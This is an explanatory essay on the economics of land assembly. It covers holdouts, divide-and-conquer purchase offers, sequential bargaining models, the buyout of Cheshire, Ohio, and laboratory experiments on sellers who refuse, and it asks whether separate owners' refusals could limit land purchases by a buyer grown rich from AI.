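# Land assembly, holdouts and whether separate owners' refusal can stop a rich buyer

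## What land assembly is, and two ways it can go wrong

Land assembly is the purchase of several separately owned parcels of land to join them into one site. Developers need it because many city plots were laid out when buildings were smaller. The American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016) explains that a plot that suits a house is often too small for an office tower, which has to earn back the cost of a lobby and lifts. *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City* (Brooks and Lutz, 2016) argues more generally that a city's fabric cannot change fundamentally unless its lot lines change too.

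Suppose a developer wants to replace the ten houses on a city block with one apartment building. Each house has a different owner, and all ten must agree to sell. Each owner would sell for no less than $500,000, or $5 million in all, and the combined site would be worth $7 million to the developer, so the project would create $2 million of value. If the developer paid $600,000 for each house, every owner would gain $100,000 and the developer would gain $1 million.

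A holdout is an owner who refuses to sell a parcel that an assembly needs. Some projects turn out to be possible without the parcel. In 2005 Edith Macefield turned down $750,000 for her house in the Ballard neighbourhood of Seattle (other accounts put the offer at $1 million), and the developers redrew their plans and built around three sides of it. Other projects have a minimum size. Shavell (2007), in *Eminent Domain versus Government Purchase of Land Given Imperfect Information*, gives the example of an airport, since aircraft need a certain length of runway and can't use a shorter one. A buyer who is refused may also have a substitute site, where the same project could be built, perhaps less profitably.

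### The blocked project and the piecemeal sale

Suppose nine of the ten owners accept $600,000 and the tenth asks for $3 million. The block would then cost $8.4 million, more than it is worth to the developer, who gives up. Nine people lose a gain they had already agreed to, and the city loses the apartments. Economists call this the holdout problem. It arises because each owner has a veto over the whole project and may try to charge for it. Where the problem is common, according to the American Economic Association's summary, builders go to the outskirts and the city sprawls.

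The opposite failure is a sale that goes through even though the owners lose more than the developer gains. Suppose the ten owners each value their house at $500,000, as before, but only while the neighbours stay. An owner left among demolished houses and building works would value the same house at $300,000. A second developer values the site at only $4.5 million and offers $400,000 a house. If the owners decided together, they would refuse, because the sale would leave each of them $100,000 worse off. But an owner who expects the other nine to sell compares $400,000 with $300,000 and accepts. If all ten reason that way, the developer gets the block for $4 million. The owners lose $1 million in total, and the developer gains $500,000.

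The damage comes from the spillover on non-sellers, which is the loss (or possibly gain) that one owner's sale causes to owners who have not sold. The outcome depends on what owners expect each other to do, because an owner who is sure that everyone else will stay turns down the $400,000. A buyer may therefore have to pay the first few sellers more than the rest. This is a form of divide and conquer, and formal models give the conditions under which it works.

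A house can be worth more with the neighbours in place. Bernstein (2011), in *Tender Offer Taking*, imagines a community of deaf homeowners around an airport. Noise keeps the market price of their land very low but hardly affects them, and over the years they have formed close ties with neighbours who use sign language and have organised a crime watch. Bernstein is criticising governments that condemn such a place because it looks cheap, but voluntary sales could also break up the community. Each family that leaves gives the others less reason to stay, and the buyer owes the remaining families nothing for that loss.

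Something close to this reasoning appeared in Cheshire, Ohio, in 2002. American Electric Power, a utility with $61 billion in revenue the year before, ran a coal plant at the edge of the village, which had 221 residents. It offered about $20 million for the whole village, with homeowners getting two to three times the assessed value, in return for a promise not to sue over illness. In the Los Angeles Times' *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind*, former mayor Scott Lucas said "we would have been happy to stay here", but that if you did not sell, "your house probably won't be worth a dime". Owners just outside the village line, whom the utility had left out of the deal, put up signs reading "Left Behind".

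Cheshire is still weak evidence that owners separately sell what they would have refused to sell as a group. The residents' side had proposed the sale, as ABC News also reported, and much of the fall in house prices came from the smokestacks, not from neighbours leaving. About a dozen people had refused to sell when the deal closed, but the mayor, Tom Reese, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Pollution Fears Power the Sale of Ohio Hamlet to Energy Company* that the majority had wanted to. The legal scholars Parchomovsky and Siegelman studied the village in *Selling Mayberry* (2004) because the sale went smoothly where theory predicted holdouts and failed collective action. They attributed this partly to the community's ties.

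Most economists who write about land assembly study blocked projects. Winn and McCarter (2018), in *Who's holding out?*, describe a "substantial literature" that treats seller holdout as a serious obstacle. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, review theories going back to 1976. The theories differ on the cause (monopoly power, the cost of bargaining, the number of sellers, or the buyer's ignorance of what owners would accept), but in most of them a worthwhile project is delayed or never happens. O'Flaherty, whose model they cite, includes spillovers on neighbouring landowners but still concludes that developers assemble too little land.

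Scholars who worry about projects that destroy more value than they create usually blame eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, quoted in the wiki article *Holdout Problem (Land Assembly)*, warn that takings can let projects go ahead even when their benefits are smaller than the owners' losses. Voluntary purchase looks safe by comparison. Kelly (2006), in *The "Public Use" Requirement in Eminent Domain Law*, argues that when a private developer buys through secret agents, land changes hands if and only if the transfer is socially desirable, because every seller has weighed the price against what the land is worth to him.

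The second developer's purchase is a counterexample to Kelly's conclusion. All ten owners consented, yet the block was worth $5 million to them and only $4.5 million to the buyer. Kelly's conclusion holds only if a house's value to its owner does not depend on who else has sold. The standard models also assume this. Miceli and Segerson give each parcel one fixed value to its owner, and Shavell draws each owner's value once, whatever the neighbours do. In such models no owner sells at a loss, so owners cannot end up selling one by one a block they would have refused to sell together. We therefore can't infer much about how common such sales are from their absence from most of the theory.

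### Three powers to refuse

An owner can refuse to sell their own parcel without anyone else's agreement. How much that refusal hinders a buyer depends on how much the buyer needs the parcel. Governments can override it through eminent domain, which the US Supreme Court allowed them to use for economic development in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005).

A group's agreement not to sell covers the whole block. The owners may promise one another to refuse, or they may live under a rule that lets them decide as one body. In *Land Assembly Districts*, Heller and Hills (2008) proposed such a rule, under which neighbours could veto a project or share in its gains. Collective refusal is the "no" that a group would give if it decided as one, and it has force only where such a rule binds the members. If the owners have only made a promise, each can still sell at any time, and the owner who fears being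 the last one left has the most reason to do so.

A local government's right to refuse permits applies to how land is used, whoever owns it. Its main instrument is zoning, the local rules that keep different uses of land apart and limit how densely people may build. Houston has no zoning districts but still regulates density through minimum lot sizes, according to *Unbundling Zoning* (2024), a paper from the American Institute for Economic Research. A zoning rule can stop a large building as surely as a holdout can, even when every owner on the block has sold. But the officials who apply the rule answer to the whole town, which may want a project that the owners on the site do not. And if they refuse a permit, the buyer keeps the land and can wait for a friendlier council.

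These powers can also disappear at the same time. In Cheshire, the village council was moving to dissolve the village once most residents had agreed to leave, so buying the houses was about to eliminate the local government too.

Buyers have several tools for assembling land. An option contract gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy a parcel at a set price within a set time, so a developer can line up a whole block before buying any of it. A contingent offer binds the buyer only if enough other owners also sell. American Electric Power, for example, could withdraw if the final list lacked the properties it most needed. A buyer can also hide its identity by signing contracts through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own, as Disney did in Florida in the 1960s. Kelly values secrecy because owners who do not know of a project cannot charge extra for the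 land needed to complete it, but secrecy also prevents them from meeting to decide whether they want the project.

### Strategic and sincere refusal

An owner who refuses strategically turns down an offer above his own valuation in order to get a higher one, while an owner who refuses sincerely values the land at more than the offer. Bernstein calls these owners "opportunistic" and "subjective-value" holdouts, and Shavell separates "strategic" from "honest" holdout. Sincere reasons can be commercial or ideological as well as sentimental. A shop may depend on customers who live nearby, and Lehavi and Licht mention owners of farmland or natural landscape who object to development on ideological or environmental grounds. Cheshire seems to have had both kinds of holdout. Some complained that the utility was being stingy, while Gladys Rife, who was 80 and had set up house there in 1940, said she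 would stay even if the church came down and she had to preach the Sunday sermon herself.

Whether a blocked project is a failure depends on which kind of refusal stopped it. The tenth owner on the block asked for $3 million. If she would have taken $500,000, her bluff stopped a project worth $2 million more than the houses were worth to their owners. If $3 million was the least she would accept, the ten houses were worth $7.5 million to their owners and only $7 million to the developer, so the block was better left alone.

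A developer may hear the same number from an owner who is bluffing and one who is attached to the house. A bluffing owner has good reason to talk about memories, and an attached one may still have a price. Later behaviour doesn't always settle the question, since somebody who refuses $600,000 and takes $900,000 may have been bluffing or may have valued the house at $800,000 all along. Even Macefield, who became a folk hero for staying put, had been about to sell two or three times, according to Barry Martin, the construction superintendent who befriended her. A refusal alone isn't a sign of greed either. If each of twenty owners independently has a 95 per cent chance of finding an offer acceptable, the chance that all twenty do is about 36 per cent. The offer may also be too low. Laboratory experimenters can check this because they assign the valuations themselves, and Winn and McCarter traced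 much of the loss in their experiments to low offers from buyers.

Bernstein proposes to separate the two groups with a procedure that ordinary purchases lack. The government would structure its offer as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a purely self-interested owner always does best by accepting. Anyone who still refused would therefore be sincere.

The difference matters more as the buyer gets richer. Money can end a strategic refusal, because the owner was holding out for a higher price. The buyer then pays more but still gets the land. Money can also end many sincere refusals, if the owner has a price that the buyer can afford. The refusals that wealth alone cannot overcome are those of owners like Rife, if they mean what they say.

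### Buyers made rich by AI

An AI-rich actor is a company, a person or possibly an AI system whose wealth comes from AI and far exceeds that of the owners it buys from. The question is whether many separate human owners, each free to refuse to sell, could limit the amount of land and other resources such an actor acquires.

The question arises only if the actor buys land rather than seizing it. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason why even very powerful AI systems might stick to buying. If a group of them expropriated humans, that would undermine confidence in property generally, and each member would have to fear being the next target. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he accepted the host's sketch of the world he has in mind, where AIs do basically all the work and humans live on the proceeds of the land and companies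 they own. Those humans could refuse to sell what they own.

Whether refusing would help the owners is a separate question. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), comes closest to addressing it. Thompson imagines an AI that wants zinc, which humans own, and that can trade for it or steal it. In his bleakest case, the AI is too strong to punish or escape and has no long-term stake in humanity. Humans' only remaining threat is to produce no more than they need to live on. The AI cannot steal goods that do not yet exist, so it pays for them in advance. The threat therefore makes the AI pay for the goods but does not stop it from getting them. Thompson also treats humanity as a single player, so his model cannot show what happens when the buyer approaches the owners one at a time.

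No study has tested that directly, so we have to infer the answer from what owners have done when ordinary rich buyers wanted their land, and from the disputes over data centres in 2025 and 2026, in which the buyers were AI companies or firms building for them.

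## When separate offers succeed and when one refusal blocks

Buying out a neighbourhood is much like taking over a company, since the buyer deals with many separate owners whose decisions affect one another. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) presents a single model for a family of such problems, from takeovers to exclusive supply contracts, and the model fits land too. A buyer publicly commits to an offer for each of N owners, who then accept or refuse simultaneously. What each owner ends up with depends on whether she sells and on who else sells. There is no bargaining, so an owner can't propose her own price.

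### Why the buyer gains when refusing gets worse

An owner accepts if the price is at least what she would have left by refusing while the others sold. Call this her refusal payoff. A buyer who knows it pays that much and no more, so Segal can write the buyer's profit as a subtraction:

buyer's profit = total surplus − sum of the owners' refusal payoffs

Total surplus is what the purchased land is worth to the buyer plus what the remaining homes are worth to the people who keep them. Prices cancel out because the owners receive what the buyer pays.

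If refusal payoffs were fixed, the buyer could raise his profit only by raising total surplus, so he would buy only land that was worth more to him than to its owners. Kelly's claim that voluntary purchases are always socially desirable amounts to this, and Segal proves it for cases where an owner who refuses is unaffected by other people's sales. In every other case the buyer can also profit by pushing refusal payoffs down. He buys too much when each sale harms the owners who stay, because every extra purchase makes refusing less attractive, and too little when each sale benefits them. For example, if a takeover bidder would run a company better than its present managers, each shareholder would like to keep her shares and gain from the rise in their value while others sell, so the bid may fail although everyone would have gained from it. Homeowners next to a derelict row that a developer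 wants to clear are in a similar position.

Segal's result requires that total surplus depend only on how many lots the buyer gets and that all owners sell in the same units. Without these conditions, the result can reverse. Segal constructs a case with two unequal sellers in which trade is excessive even though the spillovers are positive. On a real block, a corner plot may matter more than one in the middle of the row, so the result suggests whether a buyer will tend to buy too many or too few lots but doesn't guarantee it.

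### Three houses on a lane

Suppose Ames, Boyd and Cole own the only three houses on a lane. Each owner values their home at $100,000 if both neighbours stay, $70,000 if one has sold and $30,000 if both have. A buyer values each lot at $75,000. He visits each owner once, in the order Ames, Boyd, Cole, and everyone can see who has sold. An owner who is indifferent between selling and staying sells.

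We can work out what happens by starting with Cole, who decides last. If both neighbours have gone, her house is worth 30 to her, and the buyer gets it for 30. If one has gone, she wants 70, and he still gains 5 by paying it. If neither has gone, she wants 100, which is more than the lot is worth to him.

Boyd can predict all of this. If Ames has sold, Boyd can't stop the buyer by refusing, because the buyer will then pay Cole 70 and leave Boyd with a house worth 30. So Boyd accepts 30. If Ames has refused, Boyd knows that a second refusal would stop the buyer, and he wants 100. The buyer would then have to pay Boyd and Cole a total of 170 for two lots worth 150, so the buyer gives up.

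Ames can therefore save the whole lane by refusing, so the buyer has to pay her 100. He loses 25 on her house and makes 45 on each of the other two. He pays a total of 160 for land worth 300 to its owners and 225 to him. The owners would have refused a joint offer, since even 225 would not have compensated them. Ames gets exactly what her house was worth to her, and Boyd and Cole bear all of the 140 loss.

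The prices depend on whether the buyer would keep buying after a refusal. If each lot is worth only 68 to him, he will not pay Cole 70, so Boyd's refusal would stop the buying and leave Boyd with a house worth 70. Boyd therefore asks for 70, the lane costs 200, and the buyer makes 4. At 66 a lot, he drops the project. At 90 a lot, he could respond to a refusal from Ames by paying Boyd 100 and Cole 70, and still come out 10 ahead. Ames would be left with a house worth 30, so she sells for 30, as Boyd and Cole do. The buyer gets the lane for 90, although the owners value it at 300 and he values it at 270. The total he pays falls from 200 to 160 to 90 as the value of each lot to him rises from 68 to 75 to 90.

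Owners can charge an eager buyer more if he needs their particular lot. On the lane he doesn't need any particular lot, and his eagerness only makes it more believable that he will carry on without whoever refuses. It would take experiments to show whether people look this far ahead in practice.

### Unequal offers

The buyer could also make his three offers at once. If each owner expects the other two to sell, 30 apiece is enough and all three sell. If each expects the others to stay, all three turn down 30 and keep homes worth 100. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Segal's 1999 analysis selects the first outcome because it assumes that owners settle on the equilibrium the buyer likes best.

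A buyer who doesn't want to depend on expectations can offer Ames 100, Boyd 70 and Cole 30. Ames has no reason to refuse, whatever the others do. Boyd can work out that Ames will sell, so 70 is enough for him. Cole can work out that both will sell, so 30 is enough. The buyer then pays 200 for the lane and keeps 25.

| How the buyer makes offers | Ames | Boyd | Cole | Total | Sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
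| At once; each owner expects the others to sell | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Yes |
| One after another, in public | 100 | 30 | 30 | 160 | Yes |
| At once, with unequal prices that rule out refusal | 100 | 70 | 30 | 200 | Yes |
| At once, one equal price; each owner expects the others to refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | No |

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, asked what happens if the law forbids the buyer to offer different terms to different people, or to steer everybody towards the outcome he prefers. The answer depends on whether one person's sale makes the others more eager to sell. If it does, as on the lane, the two prohibitions reduce the amount sold and typically the waste as well. With simultaneous offers, both prohibitions are needed on the lane, because a ban on unequal prices alone still lets the buyer persuade everyone to accept 30,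 and a ban on steering alone still lets him offer 100, 70 and 30.

The order of the offers matters when owners differ. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proved that ranked offers of this kind stay optimal under a wide range of pessimistic assumptions about how the owners will coordinate, so the buyer does not need to know which assumption is right. In Chan's network application, people rank first if they value their links little compared with how much they matter to the people they are linked to. Among neighbours, that could be an absentee landlord whose building contains the only shop. The number of links a person has does not affect the ranking. Identical people can also get very different prices, as Ames and Cole do. The survey *Contracting for Coordination* traces such inequality to the worry of the principal, here the buyer, about which equilibrium will come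 about.

Much of this theory grew out of an argument about monopoly. In 1991 Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley described a monopolist who gets customers to sign exclusive contracts, which forbid them to buy from anyone else. A cheaper rival needs enough customers who haven't signed to cover its fixed costs. Suppose there are ten customers and the rival stays out once five have signed. Each customer would gain 12 if the rival entered, and the monopolist earns 10 per customer if it doesn't. Keeping the rival out destroys value, since the customers lose 120 and the monopolist gains 100. But the monopolist can pay five customers 12 each, give the others nothing and keep 40.

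In a correction published in 2000, Segal and Whinston argued that a monopolist who has to offer everyone the same terms depends on customers failing to coordinate, but one who can pay only some of them, or visit them in turn, does not. Visiting them in turn also costs very little. A customer who refuses while plenty of others are left to sign changes nothing, so she may as well sign for a token sum, and so may the next one. With ten customers and only five signatures needed, the monopolist never reaches anyone whose refusal would matter. A neighbourhood can have a similar threshold. If its school closes when enrolment falls below a certain number, a buyer who wants the remaining families to leave needs to buy only enough houses to close the school.

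### Owners who can be asked again

The buyer on the lane visits each owner only once, which helps Ames because he can't return after she refuses. In *Contracts and Externalities*, published in a journal in 2006, Genicot and Ray (2003) analysed both buyers who can return and buyers who can't. In their model, an agent who remains free does better the more of the others do too, as a homeowner does when neighbours stay. The model also rules out coordination failure, so no one gives in merely because of a mistaken fear about what the others will do.

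When the principal can't return, there is a single equilibrium with two phases. He first makes simultaneous offers to some of the agents, on good terms that vary between agents. He then approaches the rest one by one, and the offers drop abruptly to near the lowest payoff any free agent could be left with. Ames's 100 followed by two offers of 30 fits this pattern.

When the buyer can return, there are many possible outcomes. In some, the owners hold him off for a while, but they always give in within a finite time. The longest possible delay grows without limit as people become more patient. However, a patient owner also gives more weight to what happens after the sale. Her average payoff over the whole future stays below what she would have had if everyone had remained free, and the gap does not close however patient she is. Ray's *Credit and Insurance*, an annotated list of papers, summarizes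 the journal version as showing that agents "cannot resist an 'invasion' by the principal" or keep their best payoff.

Real developers are usually less persistent than the buyer in the model. They pay interest on land they have already bought, and their options and permits expire, so a delay of a few years may end a project even if the owners would have sold later. A buyer who does not depend on lenders can wait longer and so is more like the model's buyer.

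### Paying a neighbour not to sell

Boyd and Cole could try to pay Ames not to sell. Her sale costs each of them 70, so together they would pay up to 140 to prevent it. The buyer can raise his offer from 100 to 165 before he loses money on the lane. Boyd alone could beat that by paying Ames 66 to stay, and he would still be 4 better off than if she sold. When a buy-out destroys value, the neighbours stand to lose more than the buyer stands to gain, so in principle they can always find the money to stop it.

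Collecting the money is harder, because Boyd would rather Cole paid, and on a street of thirty houses each owner would rather someone else did. The payment also buys only one refusal, so Ames can ask for more if the buyer comes back next year. Other owners who see that threatening to sell brings in money may start making threats too.

A pact costs less, but it has to be binding. Suppose the three owners agree in advance that whoever sells first owes the other two a total of 66. Ames would then need 166 to sell, but the buyer can offer at most 165, so nobody ever has to pay the penalty. Without the penalty, an offer of 101 is enough to make Ames break the agreement. The owners also need to sign before the buyer reaches Ames, so they need to know he is coming. Some legal regimes avoid this problem by letting owners vote as a body.

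Free bargaining does not guarantee that owners will reach such a pact, either. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) studies coalitional bargaining, in which players can form groups as they negotiate. Even without coordination failures, the outcomes can be inefficient if what a player gets by leaving the talks depends on what the others do, but they are always efficient if it does not. The same condition separates the two cases in Segal's model, where owners have far less freedom to make deals with each other.

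### Private offers and secret buying

The scheme on the lane works only if Boyd can see Ames sell, because otherwise he won't accept 30. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone can observe the offers, but not when each agent sees only his own offer and has passive beliefs. An agent with passive beliefs who receives an unexpected offer still assumes that everyone else received the expected one.

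The lane example shows why. The buyer pays Ames 100 to change the minds of Boyd and Cole. If they can't see the payment, it doesn't help him, and Ames would have taken 30 anyway if she expected them to sell. So he would cut his offer to her, and she would know that he would.

Private offers are still not safe for owners. Applying Segal's 1999 condition for private contracting to the lane leaves two possible outcomes. Either everyone expects a general sale and all three sell for 30, or everyone expects the neighbours to stay, each wants 100, and nobody sells. The buyer can no longer force the first outcome, but a rumour that the whole lane is selling could still bring it about.

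Real assemblers often buy in secret, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that depends on owners seeing earlier sales. Part of the explanation is that real assemblers hide more than the private buyer in the models does. Owners in the models know that somebody is buying and lack only the terms offered to others, whereas an owner approached by a shell company may not know that there is a project at all. On the lane, that kind of secrecy would protect everyone if it lasted, because each owner would think the neighbours were staying and ask for 100. But it doesn't have to last, because Boyd needs to know about the sale of Ames's house only by the time the buyer approaches him. A buyer could therefore make his first purchases quietly at ordinary prices and then announce the project.

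A buyer who keeps his plans secret to the end gives up the pressure that visible sales put on the remaining owners. This suggests he is more worried that owners would charge too much if they knew his plans.

### When every parcel is essential

Each lot on the lane is worth 75 to the buyer whatever else he owns, and Boyd and Cole lost bargaining power by waiting. A railway line, by contrast, is nearly useless with a gap in it, so an owner on the route who waits gains bargaining power as the neighbours sell.

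Eckart (1985) was one of the first to analyze this case with game theory, followed by Strange (1995). Both studied what the parties don't know about each other. According to Miceli and Segerson, Strange's buyer doesn't know the lowest price each owner would accept. Cunningham, in a study of land assembly in Seattle, cites Eckart and Strange for the owners' uncertainty about how large a gain there is to divide.

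That second kind of ignorance makes separate owners ask for more in total than a single owner would. The argument goes back to Cournot. *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2009) recounts his example of a brass maker who has to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Suppose a site is worth between zero and $12 million more to a developer than the houses are worth to their owners, and the owners consider every figure in that range equally likely. A single owner of the whole site would do best to ask for $6 million extra, and would sell half the time. Two owners who set their prices separately would each ask for $4 million extra, because neither takes into account that a higher price also reduces the other's chance of a sale. They would ask for $8 million in total and sell one time in three. Eleven owners would ask for $11 million in total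 and sell one time in twelve. Their combined expected gain would be less than $1 million, compared with $3 million for the single owner.

When every parcel is essential, owners acting separately refuse more often than they would as a group, but on the lane they refuse less often. A rule that let owners decide together would therefore help the developer who needs every parcel and stop the buyer on the lane. Arguments about land assembly can go wrong by applying a conclusion from one of these cases to the other.

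Miceli and Segerson show that a worthwhile project can fail even when everybody knows everything. Their buyer bargains with the owners in a fixed order, splits the gain from each deal evenly with the owner across the table, and can't undo a purchase. Let V be the value of the complete site to him, R the value of each parcel to its owner, and v what a single parcel is worth to him if the project falls through. With two parcels, he has already spent the money for the earlier one when he reaches the last owner, and he would be left with only v if she refused. She gets (V − v + R)/2. The earlier seller gets (V + v + R)/4, which is less, because the buyer already knows how much he will have to pay later. He breaks even only if V is at least 2R + (R − v). For n parcels the condition is:

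V ≥ nR + (2ⁿ − 1 − n)(R − v)

The last term grows very fast. In the opening example, the ten houses are worth $500,000 each to their owners and $7 million to the developer as a site. If a single house is also worth $500,000 to the developer, he goes ahead but keeps only about $2,000 of the $2 million gain, because the last seller takes half, the seller before her takes a quarter, and so on. If a single house is worth only $400,000 to him, the completed site would have to be worth more than $106 million before he could start. That figure shouldn't be read as a forecast, because it assumes that ten sellers in a row each take half of what remains, and a developer who saw this coming would look for another kind of contract.

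Owners who can choose when to negotiate have a reason to wait. In *The Hold-Out Problem* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2000), owners choose how likely they are to negotiate, and may stay away because the last to settle has an advantage. Holdout occurs, for example, when the complete site is valuable enough to the developer, so a more valuable site gives owners more reason to wait. *A model of seller holdout* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2004) finds that, with two sellers, neither holds out unless the parcels are complements, meaning that the buyer can do more with them together than apart. As complementarity increases, holdout becomes more likely and more wasteful.

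A refusal can be wasteful without blocking the sale, though. Miceli and Segerson point out that in the 2004 model the parties eventually complete every deal that benefits both sides, so refusal only delays the sale. Cai's models from 2000 and 2003 also produce delay, which can be infinite, and the risk rises with the number of sellers. A permanent block therefore requires more than a few owners waiting for a better price. The buyer may be unable to get out of early purchases, as in Miceli and Segerson's model, or he may not know what the owners would accept.

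### What weakens the last owner

Option contracts solve the developer's problem in Miceli and Segerson's model. If he holds options on nine houses and the tenth owner demands too much, he can let the options lapse and lose nothing. She can't exploit money he hasn't spent, so selling last is no longer an advantage. The developer and the owners all share the gain equally. On the ten-house block, each owner would be paid about $682,000, a gain of about $182,000, and the developer would gain the same amount. A right to cancel earlier purchases has the same effect.

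The outcome on the lane would also change if the buyer's offers were contingent, binding only when all three owners accepted. Ames, Boyd and Cole could each keep a home worth 100 by refusing, so none of them would take less. The buyer would have to pay 300 in total and would give up. Contingent offers, which keep the last seller from holding up a good project, would therefore also protect the owners from a bad one. But the buyer chooses the contract, and if his profit comes from owners' fear of being left behind, he will prefer to make unconditional offers.

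The buyer could also make the fear worse with a contingent contract. Segal considers a principal who can make each deal depend on everybody's replies. Such a principal does best by bringing about the efficient outcome and threatening anyone who rejects the deal with the harshest punishment available. On the lane, the efficient outcome is that nobody moves. So a buyer with unlimited power to commit himself would ask each owner to pay him 70 to go away, and threaten to buy out the neighbours of anyone who didn't pay. He would collect 210, while the most he can make by buying the houses is 135.

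Schemes like this depend on every reply, and Segal doubts that they work in large groups. Suppose there are 1,000 owners and each letter of acceptance has a one per cent chance of getting lost. If everyone accepts, about ten letters will go missing, and an offer that requires all 1,000 will almost certainly lapse. A practical buyer would require acceptance from, say, 95 per cent of owners. Each owner can then assume that her reply won't decide the outcome, and the protection that the all-or-nothing clause gave to Ames, Boyd and Cole largely disappears.

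Flexible designs reduce the last owner's bargaining power more directly. Suppose a project on ten plots would be worth $7 million, and the developer has bought nine of the ten houses, which he can resell for $4.5 million. If he splits the gain evenly with the tenth owner, she gets $1.5 million for a house she values at $500,000. If he can instead build a $6 million project on nine plots, her price falls to $750,000. If the nine-plot project is worth $6.5 million, there is no gain left to split, and he might as well build around her, as the developers in Ballard did with Edith Macefield.

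In Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model, a buyer and several sellers take turns making offers, the parcels have no other use, and the buyer can stop at any time and build with what he has. The outcome depends on whether the project without the last parcel is worth more than half of the full project. If it is, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer gets the entire gain, whether or not the offers are public, because the sellers all know he could start building at once and leave the last one with nothing.

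Below one half, it matters whether the offers are public. With public offers, there is an equilibrium in which all but one of the sellers give up their parcels for nothing and the remaining one splits the value about evenly with the buyer. The others accept because they can see that the buyer would otherwise quit. When the offers are secret and the parcels are perfect complements, the buyer could always be making side deals that give him a reason to stay, so the sellers don't believe he would quit and the negotiation breaks down. Secret offers do not help the buyer in this model. Kelly's argument for secrecy still holds because it concerns hiding the project itself, so that owners never learn there is a gain to fight over.

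A substitute site helps the buyer most before he has bought anything, because he can compare the prices that owners on two blocks want and drop the more expensive block. Once he has bought nine houses on one block, the other is much less useful to him. If he has bought only options on those houses, he can let them lapse and switch.

Isolated refusals are much less likely to stop a project when the buyer has several suitable sites. If owners decide independently and each is 95 per cent likely to accept, a block of twenty has only a 36 per cent chance of selling in full. With five such blocks, all equally suitable, the chance that at least one sells in full is about 89 per cent. Stopping the project would require at least one refusal in every block. Owners in different blocks may never have met, and they have less reason to resist if they expect the project to go elsewhere anyway.

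### Conditions under which refusal holds

The models differ partly because they give bargaining power to different people. In Segal's model, owners can only accept or refuse the buyer's offer, while in Miceli and Segerson's, they split every gain evenly with the buyer. Most real owners probably have bargaining power somewhere between these two. The same few conditions still decide the outcome in most of the models.

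| Condition | Refusal tends to hold when | Refusal tends to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the parcel | The project is worth little without it | The buyer can build around it and keep most of the value |
| Effect of neighbours' sales | An owner who stays loses nothing by them | Each sale makes staying worse |
| After one refusal | The buyer would lose money by going on | He still profits from the other parcels |
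| Form of the offer | It binds only if every owner sells | He buys outright, in public, at unequal prices |
| Agreement among owners | Selling carries a penalty they can enforce | They have only promised each other |
| Time and place | The buyer has one site and little time | He can come back later or build elsewhere |

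## Laboratory experiments on sellers who refuse

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying students to buy and sell imaginary land. In the usual design, one buyer faces between one and four sellers. The experimenter privately tells each seller what her parcel is worth to her, and tells the buyer what the complete site is worth to him. The buyer makes offers over several rounds, and the sellers accept or refuse. In many designs, everyone's earnings shrink with each round that passes without a deal. Participants earn points, which the experimenter converts into cash.

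The students have no homes or neighbours to lose and little money at stake. Participants in Winn and McCarter's experiment earned about $16 each, plus $7 for turning up. The instructions called the parcels "inputs" and eminent domain a "forced sale", so that feelings about property wouldn't affect their choices. Such an experiment can't include an owner like Gladys Rife in Cheshire, because every seller in it has a price, chosen by the experimenter.

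### Low offers and strategic refusals

Winn and McCarter matched one buyer with two sellers. Each parcel was worth between 50 and 100 points to its seller. The two parcels together were worth between 100 and 250 points to the buyer, but one alone was worth nothing. In about a third of the negotiations the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, so the best outcome was no sale. The buyer had five rounds to make private, contingent offers, and each round without a deal reduced everybody's earnings by 5 per cent.

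Each of the 150 students played under one of three sets of rules, and each set was used in 45 negotiations. The baseline worked as described above. In the substitute-site version, if either seller refused, the buyer could bid for a third person's parcel, which was worth 80 per cent as much to him as the two original parcels together. In the forced-sale version, the buyer could force a seller who had refused to sell to do so. The price then depended on how much each side spent on a contest that stood in for a court case.

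Winn and McCarter reported in 2018 that participants lost 18.8 per cent of the available value in the baseline, 19.4 per cent with forced sales and 10.1 per cent with a substitute site. The table shows the breakdown from the 2016 working paper, whose totals differ slightly.

| 2016 working paper | Baseline | Substitute site | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value lost | 18.1% | 11.5% | 18.6% |
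| Lost to delay | 15.0% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Lost because a worthwhile purchase failed | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lost because the buyer got land worth more to its sellers | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Lost because the buyer chose the less valuable deal | – | 2.2% | – |
| Spent on the price contest | – | – | 13.7% |
| Sellers who refused a profitable offer | 22.6% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Average length of talks, in rounds | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

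These percentages overstate how well the baseline did, because the total includes the value of the land itself, which the sellers keep if talks fail. Baseline participants captured only 46 per cent of the value that depended on the bargaining.

Buyers were responsible for much of this. If each seller accepts any offer that covers her own valuation, a buyer with one chance to bid does best by offering each seller (V + 50)/3, where V is what the pair is worth to him. A higher offer costs him more on both parcels but makes both sellers more likely to accept. A buyer with an average V of 175 should therefore offer 75, which both sellers would accept one time in four. The average opening offer in the baseline was 58.6, which both would accept only about 3 per cent of the time. Buyers raised their bids later, but 60 per cent of their final offers were still below (V + 50)/3. Sellers refused profitable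 offers in 22.6 per cent of cases. Nine of the 32 purchases that would have created value failed, and in four of those nine no seller had refused strategically.

The benchmark is rough because it comes from a single-round game, and a buyer with five rounds has some reason to start low and see who accepts. Winn and McCarter had no formal prediction for the later rounds, since the best offer depends on whether the buyer thinks a refusal was sincere. Still, the experiment shows that an outsider could easily blame a refusal on the seller's greed when the buyer had offered too little.

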